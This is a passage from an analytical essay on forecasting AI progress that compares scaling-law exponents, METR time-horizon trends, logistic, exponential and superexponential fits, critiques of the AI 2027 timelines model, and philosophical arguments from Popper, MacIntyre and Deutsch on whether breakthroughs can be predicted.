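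The improvement is small, however. A gain that rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute grows roughly as C^0.04. The difference between the exponents of Gundlach's retro and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, also implies a gain that grows as about C^0.04. Gundlach and colleagues treat that as practically no change, while Chen and colleagues call theirs a change in the exponent. Each description is reasonable for its purpose, but how many innovations "changed the exponent" depends on which description is used.

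Reinforcement learning, in which a trained model practises on problems and learns from its successes, may matter more than any of these methods. Forethought thinks it has probably produced the largest leap in AI performance of recent years, but knows of no study that cleanly measures its compute-equivalent gain across scales. There are reasons to expect the gain to grow with scale. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from success, and small models level off much earlier than large ones. But the gain is hard to measure, because reinforcement learning follows many other training stages, any of which could affect the result, and its main benefit may be on unfamiliar tasks, which are hard to score.

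### Better data

Some of the 22,000-fold gain may have come from better training text rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven text collections from the same years. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the oldest data with the newest was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and replacing the oldest recipe with the newest was worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent.

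This fits Gundlach's finding that later changes to the transformer saved little compute. The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the move from LSTMs. Newer recipes and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that most of the measured progress might come from data quality, and much of it from a few methods whose benefits grow with scale. Earlier estimates mostly ignored both.

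Patel and Han warn against dismissing the work on models, because much of it kept very large training runs from failing. That benefit is large but hardly shows up in small runs. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since a large model has capacity to spare for mediocre text. If so, the gain from better data would shrink as compute grows. They did not run the larger experiments that could settle this.

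### How many methods changed the curve

The table puts the main comparisons on one scale by showing how much each gain grows when compute rises a millionfold. The figures are calculated from the exponents and gains above, and most are extrapolated well beyond the measurements.

| Change of method | Growth of the gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | about 48-fold |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's, from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁵ operations | about 46-fold |
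| Growing the network during training, with the added step between layers | about 1.7-fold |
| Four newer transformer components together | about 1.8-fold, or none |
| SGD to AdamW | little or none |
| AdamW to Muon | none in two studies, a decline in others |
| Attention layers to a hybrid | none detected |

Two known innovations changed the curve a great deal. Mixture of experts may be a third and reinforcement learning a fourth, but there is too little evidence to count either. A few others seem to have changed the exponent slightly, while most have only shifted the curve. Researchers have tested far more small refinements than new architectures, so these proportions don't show how likely the next major idea is to change the exponent rather than only shift the curve.

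None of these changes is as drastic as the step from exponential to subexponential time for 3-SAT. LSTMs and transformers both follow power laws, and Kaplan's recipe gives a sum of two power laws. Strictly speaking, then, the largest architectural breakthrough in language modelling changed a parameter of the power law, and training curves give little support to the argument's second premise. A forecast could still have been badly wrong. Someone who had fitted Gundlach's LSTM curve before 2017 and correctly guessed the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations would have predicted a loss about 1.3 above the irreducible level, while the modern transformer's curve gives 0.76. By the same fits, an LSTM would need several thousand times that budget to reach 0.76.

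## What a fitted curve can and cannot show about AI progress

LSTMs and transformers follow the same type of equation when researchers plot their loss against compute. But forecasts of when AI will reach a given level usually rely on curves over time, for which the type of equation is disputed. Exponential, logistic and faster-than-exponential curves can all fit data from the same dozen or so AI models well while implying very different futures.

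### What an early logistic curve hides

The early part of a logistic curve, as already noted, is almost an exponential. To see what this does to estimates of the ceiling, let t be time, t₀ the midpoint and L the ceiling:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) = L·e^(−k·t₀) · e^(kt) / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀)))

Long before its midpoint, a logistic curve is approximately the exponential A·e^(kt), where A = L·e^(−k·t₀) combines the ceiling L and the midpoint t₀. Data from this stretch can determine A and k very precisely and still leave L and t₀ unknown, because doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives the same A. Even a ceiling a thousand times higher would move the midpoint only about ten doubling times later.

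The last denominator in the equation is the factor by which the exponential is too high. The time constant, 1/k, is the time the early curve takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. Three time constants before the midpoint, the denominator is 1 + e^(−3), or about 1.05, so the exponential is only 5 per cent too high. At the midpoint it is too high by a factor of two. With a doubling time of seven months, three time constants are about 30 months, so the two curves still barely differ two and a half years before the midpoint.

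A high R² (the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for) is not much help in telling whether exponential growth is slowing. Suppose we sample a perfect logistic curve once per time constant, from ten time constants before the midpoint up to the midpoint, and fit a straight line to the logarithms. R² is 0.998. If we continue for two more time constants, the curve reaches 88 per cent of its ceiling, but R² is still 0.984 because growth over the whole period is so large that the bend at the end makes up very little of the variation. The gaps between individual points and the line are more informative. The last point is now below the line by a factor of 2.7, though a forecaster can notice this only if the error in measuring a single system is smaller than that.

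### METR's time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where good timings are missing. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. Its chance of success p falls as the task length T grows, and METR fits a logistic curve to that fall:

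p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

β sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, since p = ½ when T = h. This S-curve describes one AI on tasks of different lengths and implies nothing about whether progress over the years is S-shaped. A horizon also doesn't mean that the AI is equally unreliable on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

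The well-known trend comes from a second fit, of log h against release date. It gave a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, with an R² of 0.98. METR found that a straight line in h and a hyperbola both fitted much worse than an exponential. It rejects a logistic curve, arguing that growth has shown no sign of slowing and that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The second argument is sound, but it is also grounds for distrusting any fitted ceiling, including a distant one.

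The rate has been less stable than the form. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave these doubling times in days:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

In the first row, the new figure reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and 89 days means about 17-fold. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which makes the line steeper even though the models did not change. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

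Errors in those human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number c adds log c to every point on the chart and does not change the slope, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not test for one likely source of such an error, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

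### An S-curve through the same points

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, fits a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fitted curve's inflection point (the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up) is 6 June 2025, before the preprint was published.

They then tried a model in two parts, to reflect the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024:

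h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each part has its own curve over time, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning. When both curves are S-curves, the fit puts the base part's inflection at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part's at 6 June 2026. In this account, scaling drove the early growth until its gains ran out, and reasoning then drove further growth. The preprint also proves that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

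The preprint compares the fits by their mean squared error. The last column, added here, shows the square root of that error, which is the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, both splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
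| Two parts, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve fits far better than METR's exponential when measured by squared error in minutes, as in the table. This comparison favours the logistic curve because Ge and the Bastanis chose its parameters to minimise that error, while METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models, which have the longest horizons. Missing a horizon of 170 minutes by 10% adds 289 to the sum of squares, while missing a horizon of a few seconds by a factor of ten adds almost nothing.

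The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. With γ₂ at zero, the two-part exponential model is a plain exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve exactly. Its error is more than eight times larger because the researchers fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of the curve's form.

Ge and the Bastanis call the comparison unfair because the fits minimise different things. They also note that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's and that they measured every error on the data used for fitting. They say that multiplying base and reasoning is an assumption that still needs testing. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone can't rule out either alternative.

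### What later models scored

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. A midpoint in early June therefore implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.3 to 5.8 |
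| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 |

The first row gives the last model in the preprint's data, from an evaluation in which METR called the result "on-trend". The second is from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the third is from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.5 alone would be weak evidence against the curve, since its interval includes the ceiling of about three hours. Opus 4.6 is harder to reconcile with the curve. The new tasks raised some scores, including GPT-5's by 55 per cent, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it to about five hours, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

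METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure such models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), drawing on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

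This also counts against the two-part fit. Continuing METR's old trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about six hours for July 2026, and the two-part curve was still close to that trend then. An S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, and the base part had passed its midpoint long before. The two-part ceiling is therefore probably not much above 12 hours, compared with about 40 hours in a working week. The fit assumed no further breakthroughs, so breakthroughs in 2026 could explain the gap, but that explanation can't be tested unless someone specifies in advance which events count as breakthroughs.

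The old exponential trend also gave too low a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she set her median forecast higher, at 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. A working week is about twice what the trend implied and roughly at her 80th percentile. So growth remained exponential, but the long-run fit had too low a value for one parameter of the original argument, the growth rate.

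None of this shows that growth will stay exponential. A new logistic curve with its midpoint in 2027 or 2028 would fit the 2026 data as well as an exponential does. The later scores rule out two particular ceilings, but growth could still level off at a higher one.

### Minutes of human work and difficulty for AI

METR's equation assumes that doubling a task's length always makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. They reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with the equation

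log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ T)

Each AI has its own ability α, but all share β and the curve f, which converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, which may bend but never fall. In METR's version, f is a straight line. A second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and related tasks to be hard or easy together.

The fitted f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in the collection is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

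Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend was real by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both of their models did better than the straight-line version on all twelve scores. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs.

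The bend has little effect on the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α directly, rescaled to match METR's scale, they got almost the same points as METR (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line is accurate enough across the whole collection for its horizons to measure ability, even where they give the wrong human time. The flat stretch therefore probably doesn't explain the faster growth since 2024, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

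The data stop at about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason for f to stay straight for longer tasks. If f is flat somewhere between a week and a month, an AI whose ability rises at a constant rate will move through that range quickly and appear to have made a breakthrough. If f is steep there, the same AI will appear to have reached a limit.

A fitted curve also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks have clear criteria that a program can check, and its November update added some that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons,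 at 80 per cent success, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how AI performs in their own work. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant factor between tidy and messy work could explain such a gap, and would delay the trend without changing its slope. But Naam reports that the gap is widening. If so, the slopes also differ, and the doubling time for METR's tasks doesn't apply to ordinary research.

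### Doublings that keep getting shorter

Growth can also be faster than exponential, and this possibility played a large part in *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. With it came a timelines model for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply. One of the model's methods extends METR's 80 per cent time horizon until it reaches a threshold. The model's two main forecasters each gave about 40 per cent probability to an exponential and about 40 per cent to a "superexponential", in which every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

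The critic known as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that this choice of curve largely determines the result. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, all the doublings together take

D + D(1 − a) + D(1 − a)² + … = D/a

The model starts in 2025 with D = 4.5 and a = 0.1, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. After those 45 months, the equation gives no meaningful answer. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030, the result was a complex number.

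The sum of the first n terms is D(1 − (1 − a)^n)/a, which gives the last column below. The starting horizon is 15 minutes, and a working year has 2,000 hours.

| Doublings | Horizon | Months at a constant 4.5 each | Months if each is 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 130 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 40 | 140 million working years | 180 | 44.3 |

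One forecaster set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 1.5 months and the other, Eli Lifland, set it at ten years. With constant doublings, the higher threshold takes 28 months longer to reach. With shrinking doublings it takes less than 8 months longer, so a serious disagreement about what the job requires almost disappears from the forecast. The starting point matters just as little. titotal cites a Reddit user who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. (The full model also includes AI speeding up research and a delay while the coder becomes cheap, which the table leaves out.)

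The fraction a, by contrast, strongly affects when the curve reaches infinity, which happens after 90 months if a is 5 per cent and after 30 if it is 15 per cent. Yet the original model fixed a at 10 per cent, with no allowance for uncertainty. The forecasters gave several reasons for expecting some acceleration, including that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that METR had measured faster growth in 2024 and 2025. titotal replied that the first point is doubtful for systems that learn from examples, since there are far more examples of short tasks, and that the second could equally mean a one-off move to a faster exponential.

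titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One had shrinking doublings, with a at 8.4 per cent, and the other was an exponential whose exponent includes a squared term. Both had three parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives a few months.

Lifland read the critique before publication. He disagreed with titotal about method, but he agreed to drop one argument for acceleration and accepted that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model. An updated version from June 2025 treats a as uncertain and has a more elaborate account of how AI speeds up research. The team's main defence was that it preferred its other method, which depends less on the assumptions about time horizons. That method starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering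 tasks, and then adds estimates for the remaining gaps. titotal answered that this method still extends the time horizon in between, so the same objections apply, though less strongly.

The other method had the same problem with logistic ceilings. The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to RE-Bench scores, but they guessed its ceiling to be 2.0 and put the best human score at about 1.5. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, AI scores had already nearly reached it. The forecasters had tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found little effect, but with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach the human score of 1.5. The simulation ultimately used dates that the forecasters had set by judgement.

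Treating the parameter *a* as uncertain is a clear improvement. When *a* is zero, the equation is an exponential. When it is positive, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and when it is negative, growth slows down. One parameter covers all three forms, and the forecast shows how much the results depend on its value. But the data available in 2025 could hardly narrow that value down, so the spread of results still mainly reflected the forecasters' prior beliefs.

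Later data narrow it somewhat. In the original equation, the doubling time after t months is D − a·t, so it should have fallen from 4.5 months to about 2.5 by late 2026, and further if AI was also speeding up research. The reported figure is about 3.6 months, though it probably averages over a longer period. An earlier sign of a shortfall came in August 2025, when tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, and another user replied that the graph in *AI 2027* showed four hours for the end of that year. These results count against a doubling time that started at 4.5 months and shrank by 10 per cent with each doubling, but they are compatible with a smaller a or a single change of pace around 2024.

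### Curves with a break in them

That last possibility, one exponential giving way to a steeper one, has an equation of its own:

log h = b₀ + b₁·t + b₂·max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b₁ before the date τ and b₁ + b₂ after it. Researchers use a breakpoint test to check whether b₂ differs from zero by more than chance would explain, allowing for their search for the best τ. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for such a change around the arrival of reasoning models and found acceleration on three metrics. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found no comparable acceleration on another metric, WeirdML V2, but that metric had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

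Even a large change in the growth rate takes time to show. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four, the new curve is ahead of the old one by a factor of 2^(m/4 − m/7) after m months. The gap takes more than nine months to reach a factor of two, which is about the size of the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5. METR could see faster growth in its data in March 2025, but it warned that this might be a one-off gain from the easiest improvements. The results from 2026 made that explanation much less likely.

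Breaks can also occur in curves over compute. In 2022 Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed "broken neural scaling laws", which join several power laws smoothly. With one break, the equation is

error = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here x is compute or another measure of scale, a is the irreducible error, d is the scale at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual it is. The exponent is c₀ well below d and c₀ + c₁ well above it. An equation like this can describe a bend that an ordinary power law would miss, and it can sometimes predict how a bend will continue if it has already begun in the data.

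A fitted curve cannot show a break that has not begun. Suppose c₁ is 0.1, f is 0.5 and the break, d, lies at ten times the compute of the largest training run so far. At that run the last factor is 0.9995, so the break changes the reducible error by only 0.05 per cent, far less than the noise in real measurements. At a thousand times d, it halves that error. In the equation for time horizons, a break later than the newest model has no effect on the data at all, because max(0, t − τ) is zero for every observation and every value of b₂ fits equally well.

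## Whether future breakthroughs can be predicted

A fitted curve does not show a break that comes after its data end, so a forecaster who wants to allow for one needs other information. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can tell from past data when future insights will come or what effect they will have. The philosopher Karl Popper made the stronger claim that, for strictly logical reasons, no scientific method can predict the growth of knowledge.

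### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories, such as Marx's, that claim to predict the course of history from its laws. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument's five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
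3. Therefore we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper argues that we cannot know today what we shall know only tomorrow, since anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough's example is Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation and could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. But Malthus's forecast also assumed, in effect, that later discoveries would add little to the food supply. Popper's argument implies that Malthus could not have described those discoveries, but it leaves open whether he could have estimated their effect better.

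Popper admitted that this reason was not a logical proof, and he offered one in a separate work. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Popper accepted that economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under given conditions, and he held that history is unpredictable only to the extent that new knowledge influences it.

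Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but don't know now, it follows that nobody knows them now, but not that there will be any. The article accepts that there will be plenty, because the past is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated. This appeal to experience helps the forecaster, because the historical record that justifies expecting surprises might also show how often they come.

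### The invention of the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre borrowed an example from Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The speaker describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that giving this description was inventing the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later.

MacIntyre applies his argument only to radically new concepts. He thinks a flying machine isn't one, because anyone familiar with birds and machines could combine the two, so Jules Verne's flying machines are not a counterexample. He also excludes lucky guesses, because he is concerned with rational prediction. Much AI progress therefore falls outside his argument. Minerva, for instance, is an existing model with more training on technical text and a vote among sampled answers, which looks more like a combination of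 familiar ideas than a new concept.

Mathematics poses a different problem for the argument that breakthroughs can't be predicted. The Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis have both been precise statements for decades, though neither has been proved or disproved. Mathematicians can already say exactly what a breakthrough would settle, but not whether the hypothesis is true or how the proof would work.

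In a separate argument about mathematics, MacIntyre imagines a program that predicts which unproved formulas will be proved within ten years. He argues that it would need a procedure for identifying provable formulas, and the logician Alonzo Church gave strong reasons to believe that no general procedure of this kind exists. However, the deadline weakens this argument. Any proof that people write in ten years has a limited length, and a program could in principle check every possible proof up to that length. That would take absurdly long, but Church's theorem doesn't concern how long a procedure takes. Also, a forecaster who only wants a probability doesn't need a procedure that is always right.

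MacIntyre also raises an objection to his own argument. If radically new ideas are unpredictable, nobody can rule out a radically new idea for predicting them. He replies that he has offered no proof and can't make sense of the suggestion. But the claim that nobody will ever predict breakthroughs is still a forecast about future knowledge.

### Predicting the date without the idea

Suppose a machine tries the 10,000 combinations of a lock in random order, one per second. Nobody knows the right combination, and anyone who did could open the lock at once. Yet the machine has a 36 per cent chance of finding it within an hour and is certain to find it within three. Popper's argument that we cannot know today what we will only learn tomorrow applies to the combination, but not to when the machine will find it. To predict the timing, a forecaster needs to know how many possibilities there are and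 how fast the machine tries them.

One of MacIntyre's examples shows the same distinction. A chess player has an identical twin, and in endgames the two always make the same move in the same position. If the player learns that his twin faced this position yesterday, he can predict "I will make the move my brother made" but not "I will move the knight". Whether he can predict the event depends on how it is described. Likewise, in 2021 hardly anyone could have described Minerva, but anyone could have put a probability on "some model will score 40 per cent on this benchmark by the end of next year".

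MacIntyre concedes a lot to this reply. He lists it as a known statistical regularity that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He accepts that historians can explain how often some types of discovery occurred in particular periods. He also suggests keeping careful records of failed predictions, because he suspects the errors are not randomly distributed. If he is right, forecasters could use those records to learn how wide their error bars should be.

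The physicist David Deutsch, who follows Popper, concedes less. In an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, he imagines someone in 1900 forecasting the future of energy production. The forecast would have left out nuclear power, because radioactivity was a recent discovery and nobody knew it could be a source of energy. In a passage quoted in noah's notes, Deutsch also denies that any good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. If that is true, forecasting an idea's date without its content doesn't help, since a forecast of the date is a forecast of probabilities. A narrower line of his, quoted by Psybertron, mentions only "the unpredictability of the content of future knowledge".

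Deutsch told Walker that some probabilities can be known because they result from good explanations, such as the risk that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years or so. He said nobody can work out a figure for asteroids from elsewhere in the galaxy. The lock meets his condition because its explanation is complete. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can explain the pace of research well enough to get a probability from it. Research is less well understood than the lock, because nobody has a list of the possible ideas. But a forecast may not need such a list, since an insurer can estimate the probability of a fire without listing everything that might start one.

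The second half of Deutsch's nuclear example makes the content of a discovery seem less important. He supposes that someone in 1900 had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming. That person might have predicted that it would largely replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that there would be no global warming. The forecast would have failed because the forecaster did not foresee an environmental movement that stigmatised nuclear energy. Knowing about the breakthrough in advance was not enough without also knowing how much people would use it.

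Cotra's January 2026 forecast is a small test from AI. She did not know which new methods the year would bring, yet the time horizon reported near the end of the year was close to her 80th percentile. A single result can't show that her probabilities were well chosen, but she gave a useful range a year ahead without knowing the methods.

The rate at which breakthroughs arrive can also change. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, describes the airspeed record as a series of three or four technologies, including propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The series stopped with ramjets, at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, although someone who had carefully measured how often new engine types arrived would have expected another. It stopped because there was too little economic and regulatory will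 to develop anything faster. That was a choice about what was worth paying for, and MacIntyre treats decisions people have not yet made as a source of unpredictability separate from new ideas.

Forecasting a benchmark score also doesn't establish what a model with that score will be able to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an exchange about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Matthew Barnett had pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an earlier trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that the scores don't show why a model should be useful at 0.80 and largely useless at 0.90. Yudkowsky agreed, and complained that people point to smooth trends in quantities with no known relation to the abilities in question. Paul Christiano, a researcher who expects AI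 to advance gradually, answered that he would happily forecast gradual change in revenue, jobs or benchmark scores, and that critics who disliked those measures should propose others.

Christiano's answer seems right for abilities that can be measured. Someone who worries that text prediction is a poor guide to mathematical ability, for example, can forecast mathematical ability directly. But for an ability that nobody can yet measure, such as inventing a superweapon, the forecaster has no data series to extend and must judge where on some other curve it will appear.

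### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their larger disagreement into forecasts. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, which would give people some warning of a transformation by AI. Yudkowsky expects the decisive change to come much more suddenly. They had trouble finding a question they disagreed on, because Yudkowsky also expected steady growth until shortly before that change. According to Astral Codex Ten, they took another three months to settle on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Yudkowsky thought this somewhat more likely than Christiano did.

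In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alexander had written in 2022 that such a result should move people "a little" towards Yudkowsky, and simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose one theory gives an event a probability of 20 per cent and a rival gives it 10 per cent. If the event happens, the odds on the first theory double, so someone who began undecided should now be 67 per cent confident in it. If it doesn't happen, the odds fall by a factor of 0.8/0.9, and the same person should be 47 per cent confident.

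If the first theory is correct, each question of this kind typically multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.045, so it takes about 67 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1. In addition, the medal is evidence about how quickly AI will arrive only if each man's probability for the medal really follows from his general view. Alexander admitted that he had not followed the many comment threads that would explain the connection.

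The bet is better evidence on the narrower question of what people can forecast. Both men gave a probability to an achievement without having to say what method would produce it, and the event was definite enough for others to check. Only a long run of such forecasts could show whether either probability was a good one.

### A default for trends that nobody understands

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends forecasting from an understanding of the process wherever possible. An epidemic's course, for instance, can be predicted from how fast the disease spreads, how many people recover and how many are still susceptible. For a trend that is a complete mystery, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. By this rule, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that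 erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to.

The arithmetic needs one assumption, that the observer arrives at a random point in the process's life. Let T be its age now, and let r be the fraction of its total life that has passed, with every value of r between 0 and 1 equally likely. The total life is T/r, so the process lasts at least t longer if r is at most T/(T + t). Therefore

P(lasts at least t longer) = T / (T + t)

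This is a form of the Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very large values. At t = T the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age. For the geyser that erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of an eruption within the hour is 86 per cent (60/70). Alexander dates AI's present trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and so calculates a 22 per cent chance (2/9) that it will end within two years.

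Seven more years is the median, although he describes it as what we might expect "on average". The distribution has such a long tail that its mean is infinite, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the trend lasts at least another 63 years.

The result depends heavily on when the trend is supposed to have begun. Here is the same calculation for several starting points, most of them from Alexander's own list of landmarks:

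| Starting point | Approximate age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Early neural networks, 1950s | 70 years | 3 per cent |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11 per cent |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18 per cent |
| Alexander's date for the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22 per cent |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50 per cent |

METR's data make the last row hard to dismiss. The doubling time of its horizons has fallen considerably since 2024, so one could reasonably argue that a steeper trend has already replaced the 2019 one. The formula gives a date for a change in the curve's shape but doesn't indicate whether growth will slow or accelerate again.

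A deeper objection is that Lindy's law makes more assumptions than it appears to. If a geyser erupts every hour and last erupted 50 minutes ago, the next eruption is ten minutes away, but Lindy's law gives a median of 50 minutes. For a person of 80, it gives a median of another 80 years. Likewise, anyone who thinks AI is following a logistic curve will take a long run of growth as a sign that the ceiling is closer. The law suits a process that doesn't wear out and has no typical lifespan, and whether AI progress is like that is part of what the forecaster wants to know. Alexander himself says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means in the case of AI.

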